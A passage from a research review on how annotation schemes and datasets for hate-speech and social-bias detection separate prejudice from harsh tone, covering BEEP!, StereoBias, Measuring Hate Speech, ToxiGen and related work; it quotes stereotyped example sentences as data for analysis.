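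The hateful sentences avoid insults but still express an unfavourable view of a group. A system could recognise that view and still miss benevolent sexism or the claim that Asian people are good at maths. That the larger language models do better than the toxicity classifier is therefore evidence that they rely less on harsh words, but not that they can detect prejudice that sounds friendly.

The improvement was also uneven across languages. The larger Qwen3Guard missed between 9% and 24% of the hateful sentences in nine languages, but 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin script. It flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, so a developer who checked only for false alarms would have thought it treated Hindi speakers best. PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language, and also missed 16% of the hateful ones.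 No cut-off could correct both errors, because its scores separated hateful from harmless Arabic sentences only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.59).

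## Annotation schemes that ask about tone and bias separately

Classifiers that confuse harsh wording with prejudice may have learned to do so from their labels. If annotators give each text a single label, researchers can't tell whether it reflects the text's tone or what the text implies about a group. Several teams have therefore asked annotators more than one question about each text. Researchers can then count how often the answers coincide, and use texts that are prejudiced but sound mild, or hostile but not prejudiced, as test cases.

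To separate tone from bias, annotators have to answer a question about each for every text, and neither question can contain the other. "Is this comment hostile towards a group?" combines tone and prejudice. A question about bias that covers only unfavourable beliefs, as in ToxicBias, also combines them, though less obviously. The main published schemes all fall short of these requirements, but in different ways.

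### Separate labels for bias and hate

BEEP!, a set of 9,341 comments on Korean entertainment news, comes close to the ideal. In *BEEP! Korean Corpus of Online News Comments for Toxic Speech Detection*, Moon, Cho and Lee (2020) asked three people two questions about each comment: whether it contained gender bias, another bias or none, and whether it was hateful, offensive or neither. The researchers used the majority answer for each label and discarded 659 comments that annotators had skipped or could not agree on.

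The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of annotators. Alpha was 0.492 for bias and 0.496 for hate, which is moderate agreement. When they counted only whether a comment contained gender bias, alpha rose to 0.767. The table shows how the two labels combine, as percentages of all comments.

| | Hateful | Offensive | Neither | Total |
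|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | 10.2 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 15.7 |
| Other bias | 7.5 | 8.9 | 1.7 | 18.2 |
| No bias | 7.5 | 19.1 | 39.1 | 65.7 |

About 92% of the biased comments are also hateful or offensive, compared with 41% of the unbiased ones. A program that labeled every hateful or offensive comment biased would find nearly all the biased comments, but 46% of the comments it flagged would be unbiased. Its accuracy would be about 71%, only slightly better than the 66% from labeling every comment unbiased. The two labels are clearly related, with a correlation of about 0.49, but not closely enough for one to substitute well for the other.

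The dataset contains around 2,500 comments that are abusive but unbiased, which is plenty for testing whether a detector confuses abuse with bias. It has only about 250 that are biased but neither hateful nor offensive. This may be partly because Moon and colleagues took the 20 comments under each article that ranked highest for downvotes, and readers probably downvote open abuse more often than polite prejudice.

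The definitions of bias and hate also overlap. The guidelines present the second question as being about how aggressive a comment is, but they define hate as an aggressive stance towards people with certain characteristics, nearly the same ones listed for bias. An annotator who has just marked a comment as biased has therefore already found half of what the definition of hate requires. Severe insults to individuals also count as hate, so a comment can be hateful without being biased.

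The bias question covers any hasty assumption that someone with a certain social identity will have a certain trait or behave in a certain way. This is broader than the question in ToxicBias, which requires an unfavourable belief. One example in the guidelines, "Wife must be obedient to her husband's words", contains no insult. Praise for one person does not count as bias. Moon and colleagues report that a simple neural network wrongly classified "I think she is the prettiest among all the celebs" as biased, apparently because of the word "she".

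They also tested whether bias labels help a classifier detect hate. Adding the annotators' bias label to the start of each comment raised BERT's F1 on the hate question from 0.525 to 0.569, and they conclude that bias and hate are intertwined. The table already shows a link, since only 8% of biased comments are neither hateful nor offensive, compared with 59% of unbiased ones. A model could use the label to adjust its prediction without getting any better at interpreting the comment.

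### Separate labels for stereotypes

Two Italian projects labelled stereotypes instead of bias in general. In one of them, *An Italian Twitter Corpus of Hate Speech against Immigrants* (2018), Sanguinetti, Poletto and colleagues labelled about 6,000 tweets for hate speech and separately for aggressiveness, offensiveness, irony and stereotypes. Aggressiveness is close to tone, and a stereotype is a belief, so this scheme can in principle describe a calm tweet that contains a stereotype or an aggressive one that does not.

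Sanguinetti (2019), in *Error analysis in a hate speech detection task*, calls these extra categories "orthogonal" and uses them to study the mistakes of five classifiers. Annotators can combine the answers freely, but the answers may still be correlated. In BEEP!, for example, the questions also allow every combination, yet some are rare.

*HaSpeeDe 2 @ EVALITA2020* (Sanguinetti, Comandini and colleagues, 2020) describes the second project, a contest for classifiers. The dataset contains 8,012 tweets and 500 news headlines, according to *HaSpeeDe 2 Dataset* (Frenda, Russo and colleagues). One task was to detect hate speech against immigrants, Muslims or Roma people, and another was to detect stereotypes.

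Sanguinetti and colleagues report best macro-F1 scores for hate speech of 0.81 in tweets and 0.77 in headlines. For stereotypes, the best scores were 0.77 and 0.72. Stereotypes may be harder to recognise because fewer words signal them. But 14 teams attempted the hate-speech task and only six the stereotype task, which would also tend to make the best hate-speech score higher. Italian tweets about these three groups probably contain few flattering stereotypes, so the contest did little to test whether systems could detect prejudice expressed as praise.

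StereoBias, the dataset that Tomar and colleagues built for *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection*, also labels stereotypes and bias separately. They discarded the source sentences' original labels because earlier research had found them inaccurate. Three annotators relabelled every sentence, using written guidelines and discussing disagreements in regular meetings. They treated bias as prejudicial or unfair discrimination for or against a person, group or set of ideas.

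Annotators agreed more on stereotypes (kappa 0.77) than on bias (0.62). Classifiers also did better on stereotypes. RoBERTa, for example, reached a macro-F1 of 0.90 for stereotypes and 0.74 for bias when trained on each label alone. Recognising a generalisation is apparently easier than deciding whether a sentence is unfair.

The published examples cover all four combinations:

| | Stereotype | No stereotype |
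|---|---|---|
| **Bias** | "They always show up when there is something free, because they are poor people." | "The fact that she was a fat slob somehow did not bother me." |
| **No bias** | "Women don't know how to drive." | "My friend is Ghanaian. He is good at sports." |

The sentence about women drivers would be a standard example of social bias under most definitions, including those of Sahoo and colleagues and Evans and colleagues, but StereoBias labels it a stereotype without bias. The sentence about the "fat slob" makes no claim about any group, yet it is labeled biased, and its contemptuous wording is the most obvious reason. If these examples are typical, the bias label partly reflects contempt for a particular person, while the stereotype label covers much of what other researchers call bias. A few sentences can't establish that, but anyone using the dataset to train a bias detector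 should check which label is closer to what they want to detect.

Neither label is separate from tone, which the annotators did not rate.

### Questions about the target and the implied belief

In *Social Bias Frames*, a 2020 scheme by Maarten Sap and colleagues, annotators record separately whether a post could offend someone, whether the writer meant to offend, and whether the post concerns a social group. If it does, they name the group and write down the belief that the post implies. For example, the remark that a company shouldn't lower its standards to hire more women contains no insult, but it implies that women are less qualified.

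When annotators write down the belief, researchers can check whether it is in the text and whether it is flattering. But the question about offensiveness doesn't measure tone, because people may find the remark about hiring offensive for the belief behind it, however politely the writer put it. To learn about tone, researchers would have to add a question about the wording.

Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, take a similar approach to definitions. They list five matters that anyone defining hate speech should settle:

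- which groups can be targets
- whether these include socially dominant groups
- whether it matters who is speaking
- what kind of negative reference to the group is required
- what consequences the text could have.

They leave most of the choices open. A definition of hate speech might exclude attacks on dominant groups, treat them like attacks on any other group, or include only the worst, such as calls for violence. The police and a social media company could reasonably choose differently.

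Khurana and colleagues, however, require a negative reference to be aimed at a group or explicitly related to someone's membership of one. "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but it isn't hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a minority. It becomes hate speech if the writer adds a slur for that minority. Annotators following this rule would not have given a "hateful" label to the tweet Verma and colleagues found in which a user swears about leaving Twitter.

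The rule correctly excludes hostility that has nothing to do with prejudice, but it also excludes friendly prejudice, because the reference to the group must be negative. That is reasonable for hate speech, which is all that Khurana and colleagues set out to define. A definition of social bias could keep the link to group membership and drop the requirement that the reference be negative. It would also need to cover coded language, which avoids naming the group explicitly.

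### Bias first, severity second

*IndRegBias* (Panda, Anil and Shukla, 2026) does drop the requirement. Its dataset contains 25,000 Reddit and YouTube comments about India's states and regions, many of them in a mixture of English and Indian languages. Annotators first decided whether a comment spread a stereotype, positive or negative, about a region or its people, politics or culture. They were to rate severity and record the targeted region only for comments that did. They marked 13,015 comments (52%) as biased.

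| Severity | Definition | Example | Share of biased comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Slight bias, satire or a positive stereotype | "Himachalis are so sweet." | 29% |
| Moderate | A clear negative stereotype, meant to mock | "Jharkhand is just a jungle." | 51% |
| Severe | Discrimination, racism or dehumanisation | "North Indians are just casteist and illiterate" | 20% |

An advantage of this order is that annotators can label a pleasant-sounding comment biased without also labeling it hateful, so a classifier trained on the bias label will see some examples of prejudice expressed as praise. Pride in one's own region does not by itself count as bias, so "Proud to be an Assamese" is labeled unbiased.

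The severity scale is less useful for studying tone because it combines a comment's harshness with the writer's intent and the comment's potential harm. Positive stereotypes are always labelled mild, whatever their effect on the people they describe. Some unflattering remarks, such as "Biharis have a weird accent", are also labelled mild, so a researcher can't isolate the flattering comments by selecting the mild ones.

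A bigger limitation is that unbiased comments receive no severity rating. An angry complaint about traffic and a cheerful travel tip would both get a 0. Researchers therefore can't use these labels to calculate how strongly bias and harshness are correlated, or to check whether unbiased comments are calmer than biased ones. They can do both with BEEP! because its annotators answered the second question about every comment.

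Agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.91 for bias and 0.83 for severity and region combined. The annotators worked in two groups of three. Since this kind of kappa compares two sets of labels, the figures probably measure agreement between the groups. If the members of each group settled their differences first, agreement between individuals would have been lower.

### Ratings combined into a single score

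The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has the most elaborate scheme. It contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, labelled by 11,143 annotators. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, wanted to measure hatefulness on a continuous scale instead of with a yes-or-no label. They placed support for genocide at the top, followed by violence, dehumanisation, hostility and bias. Neutral comments are in the middle, and replies to hate speech and supportive comments are at the bottom.

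Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, most of them on a five-point scale. They first rated how positive or negative its sentiment was. They then said whether it concerned a social group and, if so, rated how it treated that group. A statistical model combined all the answers into one score. The table shows seven of the ten questions.

| Question | Difficulty | Correlation with the score |
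|---|---|---|
| How negative is the comment's sentiment? | −2.62 | 0.83 |
| Is it disrespectful towards the group? | −2.26 | 0.85 |
| Does it insult the group? | −0.94 | 0.84 |
| Does it call the group inferior? | −0.51 | 0.65 |
| Does it dehumanise the group? | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Is it hate speech? | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Does it call for the killing of many members of the group? | 3.11 | 0.44 |

The model comes from educational testing, where examiners need to allow for hard questions and strict markers. Let p(k) be the chance that an annotator gives rating k, and p(k − 1) the chance of the next lower rating. Then:

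log [p(k) / p(k − 1)] = θ − δ − s − τ

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, the score the researchers want. δ is the difficulty of the question, and s is the annotator's "severity", meaning their reluctance to give hateful ratings. τ allows for some steps on a rating scale being harder to take than others. The model finds the values that best fit all the ratings.

Kennedy and colleagues give "They are arabs. Do you need any other explanations?" as an example of bias, with a score of 0.90. Suppose that s and τ are both 0. For sentiment, the formula gives 0.90 + 2.62 = 3.52, so the odds are about 34 to 1 in favour of the more negative of two neighbouring ratings. For the question about killing, it gives 0.90 − 3.11 = −2.21, or odds of about 9 to 1 against the higher rating. Raters are therefore expected to give a mildly hateful comment a negative rating for sentiment but a low rating on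 the question about killing.

One benefit is that annotators don't have to agree, because the model can correct for disagreements that arise only because one person is stricter than another. In *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that agreement (alpha) was below 0.5 on all ten questions, and markedly lower on whether a comment treats a group as inferior or superior. Agreement was better on which kind of group a comment targets, at above 0.60 for everything except age.

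The model cannot correct an error that all annotators make. If they all rate harshly worded comments as more disrespectful than they are, the model will count the excess as hatefulness.

### Whether the score separates tone or absorbs it

The score includes tone by design, because sentiment is one of its components. Sentiment is also one of the most influential, with a correlation of 0.83 with the final score, compared with 0.62 for the direct question about hate speech and 0.65 for the question about inferiority, which comes closest to asking about a prejudiced belief. This comparison is not entirely fair, because each answer helps determine the score and very few comments call for killing. But the number of rating levels also gives sentiment more weight. In this family of models, when the same annotators answer the same questions, the score depends only on the sum of their ratings. Sachdeva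 and colleagues describe a version in which sentiment can contribute up to 4 of a possible 21 points per annotator, and inferiority only 1.

Kennedy and colleagues also compared their score with two of Jigsaw's classifiers. It correlated more strongly with general toxicity (0.66) than with identity attack (0.42), although the scale is meant to measure attacks on groups. This is consistent with the evidence above but suggestive at most, because identity-attack scores may be bunched near zero, which would weaken a linear correlation.

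Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, looked for the vocabulary that best predicts the score in comments about people of colour. They found slurs, talk of killing and comparisons with vermin at the hateful end, and thoughtful discussion of race and praise for musicians and performers at the other. Their model explained 66% of the variation in scores, and the annotators' own race made only a small difference to the pattern. The main direction in the data therefore runs from abuse to praise. However, their method averages the meanings of the words in a comment, so it would mostly miss prejudice that depends on how the words fit together.

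A scale like this has no sensible place for benevolent sexism. A comment that women are purer than men expresses positive sentiment and calls the group superior, and annotators' answers on both points lower its score. It would probably score near the supportive end, beside expressions of solidarity. Kennedy and colleagues define bias as a preference against a group, so this isn't a mistake on their terms, but it means that a low score is no evidence that a comment is free of prejudice.

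The separate answers are more useful than the score for studying tone. The sentiment question doesn't mention groups and applies to every comment, including those that aren't about a group. A researcher could select comments that annotators rated as positive in sentiment but also as treating a group as inferior, and would probably find some backhanded compliments. Flattering stereotypes would be harder to find because no question covers whether a comment generalises about a group, so the ratings can't separate "Asians are good at math" from ordinary praise.

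### How instructions change the answers

Asking about tone and bias separately may still not get the answers researchers intended, because annotators judge tone by their own standards. In a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, annotators labeled fewer tweets "offensive" when they were told each tweet's likely dialect. Khurana and colleagues suggest that, without this information, annotators may have misunderstood what the writer meant. If so, a question about tone can introduce bias that classifiers learn, just as a question about hate can.

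The definition given to annotators also matters. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*. They had 354 Americans each rate six news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For each kind, they wrote three definitions based on different ideas in the literature. One definition of "linguistic bias" was about slanted word choice, another about grammar that hides or stresses who did something, and the third about demeaning labels. Each definition had a short and a long version, and each participant saw only one version of one definition for each kind of bias.

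Three groups rated the same collection of articles for linguistic bias, each using a different definition. The average rating was 3.77 with the definition about word choice, 3.40 with the one about grammar and 2.97 with the one about labels. Length made little difference, so the ratings changed because of what the definitions said.

The researchers gave the same definitions to four language models. The table shows the largest gap between the average ratings for any two definitions, and the agreement between people who used the same definition.

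| Kind of bias | People | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Agreement between people (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 0.84 | 1.47 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 0.17 |
| Gender | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Political | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Context | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The models responded more strongly than people in all but one case. Developers who ask a language model to find bias should therefore expect its answers to depend heavily on how they define "bias".

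The choice of definition had little effect on any single human rating, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings of linguistic bias and 1% for gender bias. Disagreement between individuals was much larger, and when rating gender bias, people who had read the same definition agreed barely more than they would by chance. The definition still matters for a dataset because individual differences tend to average out over thousands of labels, while a consistent shift caused by the definition remains and a classifier would learn it.

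Wessel and colleagues studied slant in news, and only their gender category comes close to social bias. They also did not compare a definition limited to unfavourable beliefs with one that includes flattering ones. Including flattering beliefs changes the idea being defined rather than the length of the definition, so their results give some reason to expect it to alter the labels. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving two groups of annotators the same comments and varying only whether the definition mentions positive stereotypes.

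### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Whether disagreement is a problem depends on what the labels are for. Röttger and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply the researchers' rules and set aside their own views. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views, and researchers expect them to differ. Wessel and colleagues cite this work as showing that the two approaches produce fundamentally different hate-speech datasets from the same content.

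The case for prescriptive annotation is that most classifiers are supposed to apply one standard. A company with a written policy, for example, needs labels that follow it. When annotators disagree, either someone has made a mistake or the rules are unclear, and researchers can fix both problems. They can also write rules about tone, such as that swearing alone is never evidence of bias but a compliment can be. Khurana and colleagues argue that most of the hate-speech datasets they examined should ideally be prescriptive, because their creators meant them for training classifiers, but that many use definitions so loose that they unintentionally allow annotators' personal opinions to influence the labels.

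The main argument for descriptive annotation is that people disagree about what is prejudiced, and prescribing a single answer would hide the differences that Goyal and colleagues found between groups of raters. The researchers who write the rules may also be the ones who fail to see the prejudice. Descriptive labels also let researchers study how readers react to tone. Telling annotators not to mistake harshness for bias would spoil an experiment on whether they do.

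Written guidelines alone do not guarantee consistent labels. Moon and colleagues tried to write precise guidelines for BEEP! and still got an alpha of about 0.49 from 32 annotators. StereoBias, with three annotators who met regularly, and IndRegBias, with six students, both report higher agreement. This is weak evidence that discussion helps people apply a rule in the same way, because the texts, questions and statistics all differ. A small team may also agree because its members share assumptions. All three StereoBias annotators were Indian, and Tomar and colleagues warn that this may have influenced the labels.

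A dataset can take a different approach to each question. Researchers can define what counts as expressing a belief about a group, with rules for quotations, jokes and compliments, so a prescriptive question suits bias. How harsh a text sounds depends on the reader, so there is little point in prescribing an answer. Researchers could instead ask a varied group of people for their own impressions of tone and keep every rating. If different people answered the two questions, rating the tone could not affect anyone's answer about bias, although the tone of the text itself still could.

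## Datasets that include negative text without bias and polite text with it

Asking separate questions about tone and bias helps little if nearly every text about a group is hostile. The questions in *Social Bias Frames*, for example, let annotators mark a flattering text as prejudiced or a bitter one as free of prejudice. But Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) report in *ToxiGen* that more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people in the Social Bias Frames data are toxic. A classifier could fit those labels well by flagging every mention of Jewish people. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) argue in *Implicitly Abusive Language* that abuse without abusive words is hard to learn from existing datasets and that their design has to change.

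Two kinds of text are missing: negative remarks about a group that involve no prejudice, and prejudiced remarks in a neutral or friendly tone. Researchers have tried to find them with narrower searches and, when that failed, have edited existing texts or produced new ones.

### Negative sentences about the same groups

For *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*, Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2022) collected 2,221 negative English sentences about identity groups. They searched Twitter for mentions of gay people, Jews, Muslims or women followed by a negative verb. "Muslims terrorize the world daily" and "Muslims despise terrorism" both fit the pattern. They excluded sentences with abusive words, removed hashtags such as "#banIslam", and limited how many sentences came from any one user or used any one verb. Five crowdworkers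 judged each sentence. A majority considered 56% of the sentences abusive, and the rest include "Jews grieve for Orlando".

Since both classes come from the same search, a classifier can't tell them apart by a group's name or a negative tone alone. The table shows how well several classifiers performed. The first four are versions of RoBERTa, each trained on an older dataset. DynaHate, also called DynaB, is a collection of hateful and harmless texts that annotators wrote to challenge classifiers.

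| Classifier | Abusive sentences found | Other negative sentences flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 22% | 17% | 0.46 |
| Trained on Social Bias Frames | 90% | 74% | 0.56 |
| Trained on ImplicitHate | 58% | 33% | 0.62 |
| Trained on DynaHate | 98% | 80% | 0.54 |
| Perspective | 65% | 41% | 0.62 |
| Wiegand and colleagues' rules | 76% | 32% | 0.72 |
| One human annotator | 85% | 22% | 0.82 |

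Wiegand and colleagues calculate macro-F1 from average precision and average recall, which gives DynaHate 0.66, the highest score among the older datasets. The table uses a plain average instead, which puts DynaHate behind Perspective because the classifier trained on DynaHate flagged four-fifths of the harmless sentences.

This is partly because more than 80% of DynaHate's harmless texts about the four groups quote abuse, negate it, or are neutral or positive. A classifier can learn from them that "not" and praise are signs of harmless text, but still treat every plain negative statement about a group as abuse.

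Wiegand and colleagues' own classifier looks for sentences that meet two conditions. The sentence must make a general claim, which excludes reports of a single event, such as "Muslims vandalise newspaper offices in Odisha over publication of Mohammed's images". It must also present the group either as wrongdoers or as holding attitudes that most people would reject. To detect such attitudes, the classifier compares how the sentence says the group feels about something with how people usually feel about it. "Muslims dislike peace" meets this condition because people usually like peace, but "Women abhor violence" does not, because most people dislike violence too. The classifier therefore uses sentiment as evidence of what the sentence claims about the group.

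Replacing the programs' judgments about events, wrongdoers and attitudes with human answers raised macro-F1 from 0.72 to 0.78. That is close to the human score of 0.82, which is slightly inflated because the annotator's own vote counted towards the majority.

The researchers also collected 970 German sentences in the same way. A multilingual model trained only on the English sentences scored 0.81 on them, while a model trained on a German dataset of abusive tweets scored 0.64. This is good evidence that training on a small dataset with the right contrasts can work better than training on a larger collection of ordinary abuse. Some of the advantage may come from the shared search method, though, since the model could have learned which negative verbs people tend to use in abuse.

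The search pattern also misses many abusive remarks. In samples of abusive text from two older datasets, the group was the one acting in 80% to 84% of cases, 70% of the predicates were verbs, and 79% to 92% of those verbs were negative. If these features are independent, the pattern would cover only about half of such remarks. It would miss "Once again, we find Jews and money money money", for example. Some labels also depend on the reader. "Women overuse makeup" could be read as a report or a prejudice, and an atheist might find "Muslims surrender to God's will" more insulting than a believer would.

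### Hostility, criticism and discussion of prejudice

Criticism of a government can also be negative without being prejudiced. In *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*, Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues (2020) labeled it separately in a dataset of 20,000 tweets from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. They searched for tweets with hashtags about the virus and East Asia, then sampled half the dataset at random and half from tweets with hashtags hostile to East Asia.

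In a trial round, annotators marked nearly every tweet with a prejudiced hashtag as prejudiced, even when the rest of the tweet was neutral. Vidgen and colleagues therefore replaced the hashtags with neutral topic labels before the main annotation began. Two trained annotators judged each tweet, and an expert settled disagreements.

| Class | Tweets | Example | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
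| Hostility | 3,898 | "Those oriental devils don't care about human life" | 0.53 |
| Criticism | 1,433 | "the CCP hid information relevant to coronavirus" | 0.27 |
| Discussion of prejudice | 1,029 | "It's not racist to call it the Wuhan virus" | 0.46 |
| Counter-speech | 116 | "it isn't right to blame China!" | 0.33 |
| Unrelated | 13,528 | – | 0.64 |

Annotators found criticism the hardest class to agree on. In 347 cases, the expert chose a class that neither annotator had picked. Most often, one annotator had chosen hostility, the other had found nothing relevant, and the expert chose criticism.

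The best classifier, a version of RoBERTa, has a published macro-F1 of 0.83, but this is probably an average weighted by class size. Vidgen and colleagues analysed 340 errors among 2,000 validation tweets. If those were all the errors, accuracy was 83%, the same as the F1 and the average recall, as expected with a weighted average. The classifier correctly labelled about 92% of unrelated tweets, so 83% accuracy overall would mean it correctly labelled only about 65% of the others.

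The classifier's most common mistake was confusing hostility with criticism, which accounted for 29% of the errors. That is about 99 tweets, or nearly a fifth of the 530 or so hostile and critical tweets in the validation set. In another 9%, it confused unrelated tweets with discussion of prejudice, which the researchers merged with counter-speech for this test. In 13% of the errors, the classifier recognised hostility or criticism but got the target wrong. Many of these tweets mentioned China while attacking someone else, such as women or gay people. In a further 17%, the researchers decided that the classifier was right and the annotators were wrong.

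The dataset is less useful for separating tone from prejudice because its line between hostility and criticism partly follows tone. Vidgen and colleagues say that the example of criticism in the table could become hostility if the writer said "It's just like the CCP to hide information". Both versions attack a political party, but the second is more contemptuous. Intense anger at the Chinese government can therefore count as hostility even if the writer has no prejudice against Chinese people. A classifier that only learned to tell harsh remarks from milder ones would get many of these labels right.

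### Sexist claims and rude phrasing

*Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen et al., 2020) distinguishes toxicity from bias more cleanly by having annotators label a text's content and phrasing separately. For content, they chose from categories such as stereotypes, expectations about how women should behave, and support for inequality. For phrasing, they chose between civil, uncivil, and uncivil because of someone's sex. "Women are inferior to men" is civil in phrasing but sexist in content. A text counts as sexist if either its content or its phrasing is labeled sexist.

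The researchers based the content categories on psychological questionnaires that measure sexist attitudes, including Glick and Fiske's. They also used 764 statements from such questionnaires as test texts, and collected tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but". They removed the phrase before showing the tweets to annotators, because it had made annotators expect sexism. They then had crowdworkers label samples from older datasets by the same rules.

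| Source | Texts labelled | Judged sexist |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and Mamidi's benevolent tweets | 678 | 27% |
| Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets | 678 | 41% |
| Waseem and Hovy's other tweets | 678 | 1% |
| "Call me sexist, but" tweets | 1,280 | 60% |
| Questionnaire statements | 764 | 70% |

Most of the tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled sexist did not qualify as sexist. Some were only abusive, such as one hoping that a contestant on *My Kitchen Rules* would be hit by a bus.

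The low figure for benevolent tweets is harder to interpret. Jha and Mamidi had searched for hashtags such as "#adaywithoutwomen" as well as phrases, and may have included tweets that were about women but not sexist. The crowdworkers may also have failed to recognise friendly sexism. They disagreed with the questionnaires about only 21 statements, but most of those expressed benevolent sexism or sexism against men. Whatever the reason for the low figure, the finding that 83% of the benevolent tweets have a positive tone comes from a collection in which only about a quarter of the tweets are sexist by Samory and colleagues' standard.

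Jha and Mamidi's classifier results need similar caution. One simple classifier found 69% of the benevolent tweets with a precision of 0.97, but only 33% of the hostile ones. If friendly sexism is harder to recognise, the classifier should have found a larger share of the hostile tweets. It probably learned the search phrases. "Like a man" was one of them, and "think like man" and "act like man" are among the most common word sequences in the benevolent tweets. Jha and Mamidi's best classifier scored 0.87 overall, but labelling every tweet non-sexist would have been right for 71% of them.

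Perspective did worse on the tweets than any other method Samory and colleagues tried, including a rule that flagged every text with a gendered word such as "mother". Within the benevolent collection, the sexist tweets had higher toxicity scores than the non-sexist ones. But they scored lower than the non-sexist tweets in the hostile collection, so no single cut-off could work for both collections.

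### Removing sexism with small edits

To create harmless texts that resemble sexist ones, Samory and colleagues asked crowdworkers to remove the sexism from a text while changing as little as possible. For example, a crowdworker could make "women are usually not as smart as men" harmless by deleting "not" or by replacing "smart" with "tall". The crowdworkers produced about 2,200 edits of 1,303 texts. Other crowdworkers checked the edited texts, and the researchers discarded the 2.3% that were still sexist.

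These edits were difficult for classifiers trained only on the original tweets. A simple word-based classifier scored around 0.90 on tweets from the two older collections, but below 0.70 when edited tweets replaced the non-sexist ones in the test set. When edits also replaced half of the non-sexist training tweets, scores improved on the edited test set and did not fall on the original one.

However, the edits seem to have introduced a new shortcut. The table shows the weights of some words in the word-based classifier. A positive weight pushes a text towards the sexist class, and a dash means the word was not among the five strongest for its class.

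| Word | Trained on original tweets | Trained with edits |
|---|---|---|
| "women" | – | 3.19 |
| "girl" | 2.94 | 3.28 |
| "man" | 2.05 | 2.80 |
| "people" | −1.11 | −1.77 |
| "person" | – | −1.12 |
| "kat" | −1.07 | – |

Samory and colleagues consider this an improvement, because the classifier no longer relies on the name of a television contestant. But it now relies more on whether a text mentions women or men. Crowdworkers could easily make a sexist tweet harmless by replacing "women" with "people". If they often did, the classifier would learn to treat "people" as a sign of harmless text, and might then flag harmless remarks about women. The edited test can't reveal this, because all its non-sexist texts come from the same editing process.

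Researchers could avoid some of this by requiring every edit to keep the group's name and change only the claim. They could also have people add prejudice to harmless texts without changing the tone. A classifier could then no longer treat signs of editing as evidence that a text is harmless.

The edits helped less with detecting polite sexism. Samory and colleagues trained BERT on texts from all the sources and tested it on the questionnaire statements, which are mostly neutral in tone. Its macro-F1 was 0.60 without the edits and 0.63 with them, compared with 0.72 for the best classifier trained on the statements. Tweets from the benevolent collection also remained among the hardest to classify.

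### Machine-written prejudice

Hartvigsen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write the missing texts. For each of 13 groups, including Muslims, women and people with physical disabilities, they collected examples of harmless sentences and of toxic sentences without slurs or swearing. They gave GPT-3 five examples at a time, and it continued the list with a new sentence in the same style. One result is the claim that Black people "have been bred to be good at sports and entertainment" but little else.

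The ToxiGen dataset has 274,186 statements, 98% of which contain no profanity. About half of the statements about each group are toxic, so a group's name alone barely helps predict the label.

For 14,174 of the statements, the researchers also made the text harder to classify. As GPT-3 added each word, their method ranked the candidates by a combination of two probabilities:

score = 0.5 × log P(word) + 0.5 × log P(wrong label)

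The first term favours words to which GPT-3 assigns a high probability, which keeps the text fluent. The second favours words that make HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, more likely to choose the wrong label, which was "harmless" if the examples were toxic.

ToxiGen labels each statement according to the examples GPT-3 received, but GPT-3's output did not always match them. People rated 8,960 of the statements. Among those generated from toxic examples, they found only 58% of the ordinary statements toxic, and 67% of the statements written to mislead HateBERT. Ordinary statements make up 95% of the dataset, so about 42% of its toxic labels, or more than 55,000, may be wrong. The harmless labels were right at least 90% of the time.

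Training on ToxiGen still improved two existing classifiers. The table shows their AUC before and after.

| Test texts | HateBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, checked by people | 0.57 → 0.96 | 0.57 → 0.93 |
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| ImplicitHate | 0.60 → 0.67 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.54 |

The gains were far larger on machine-written text than on the three human-written datasets, so a large part of what the classifiers learned was probably specific to GPT-3's sentences. People would not easily notice the difference, since most raters judged about 90% of the statements to be human-written. Harmless and toxic statements also differ in length. For example, harmless statements about women average 64 characters and toxic ones average 81.

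ToxiGen balances group names and removes most profanity, but its toxic half may still be more negative on average than the other half. Hartvigsen and colleagues report no sentiment scores for either.

### Hand-written tests

*HateCheck* (2020), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, is a set of short sentences for testing classifiers rather than training them. Each of its 29 tests covers one kind of text, such as slurs, threats or negation. Eighteen tests cover hateful text, and eleven cover harmless text that resembles it. The researchers wrote every harmless sentence as a contrast to a hateful one, with as few changes as possible.

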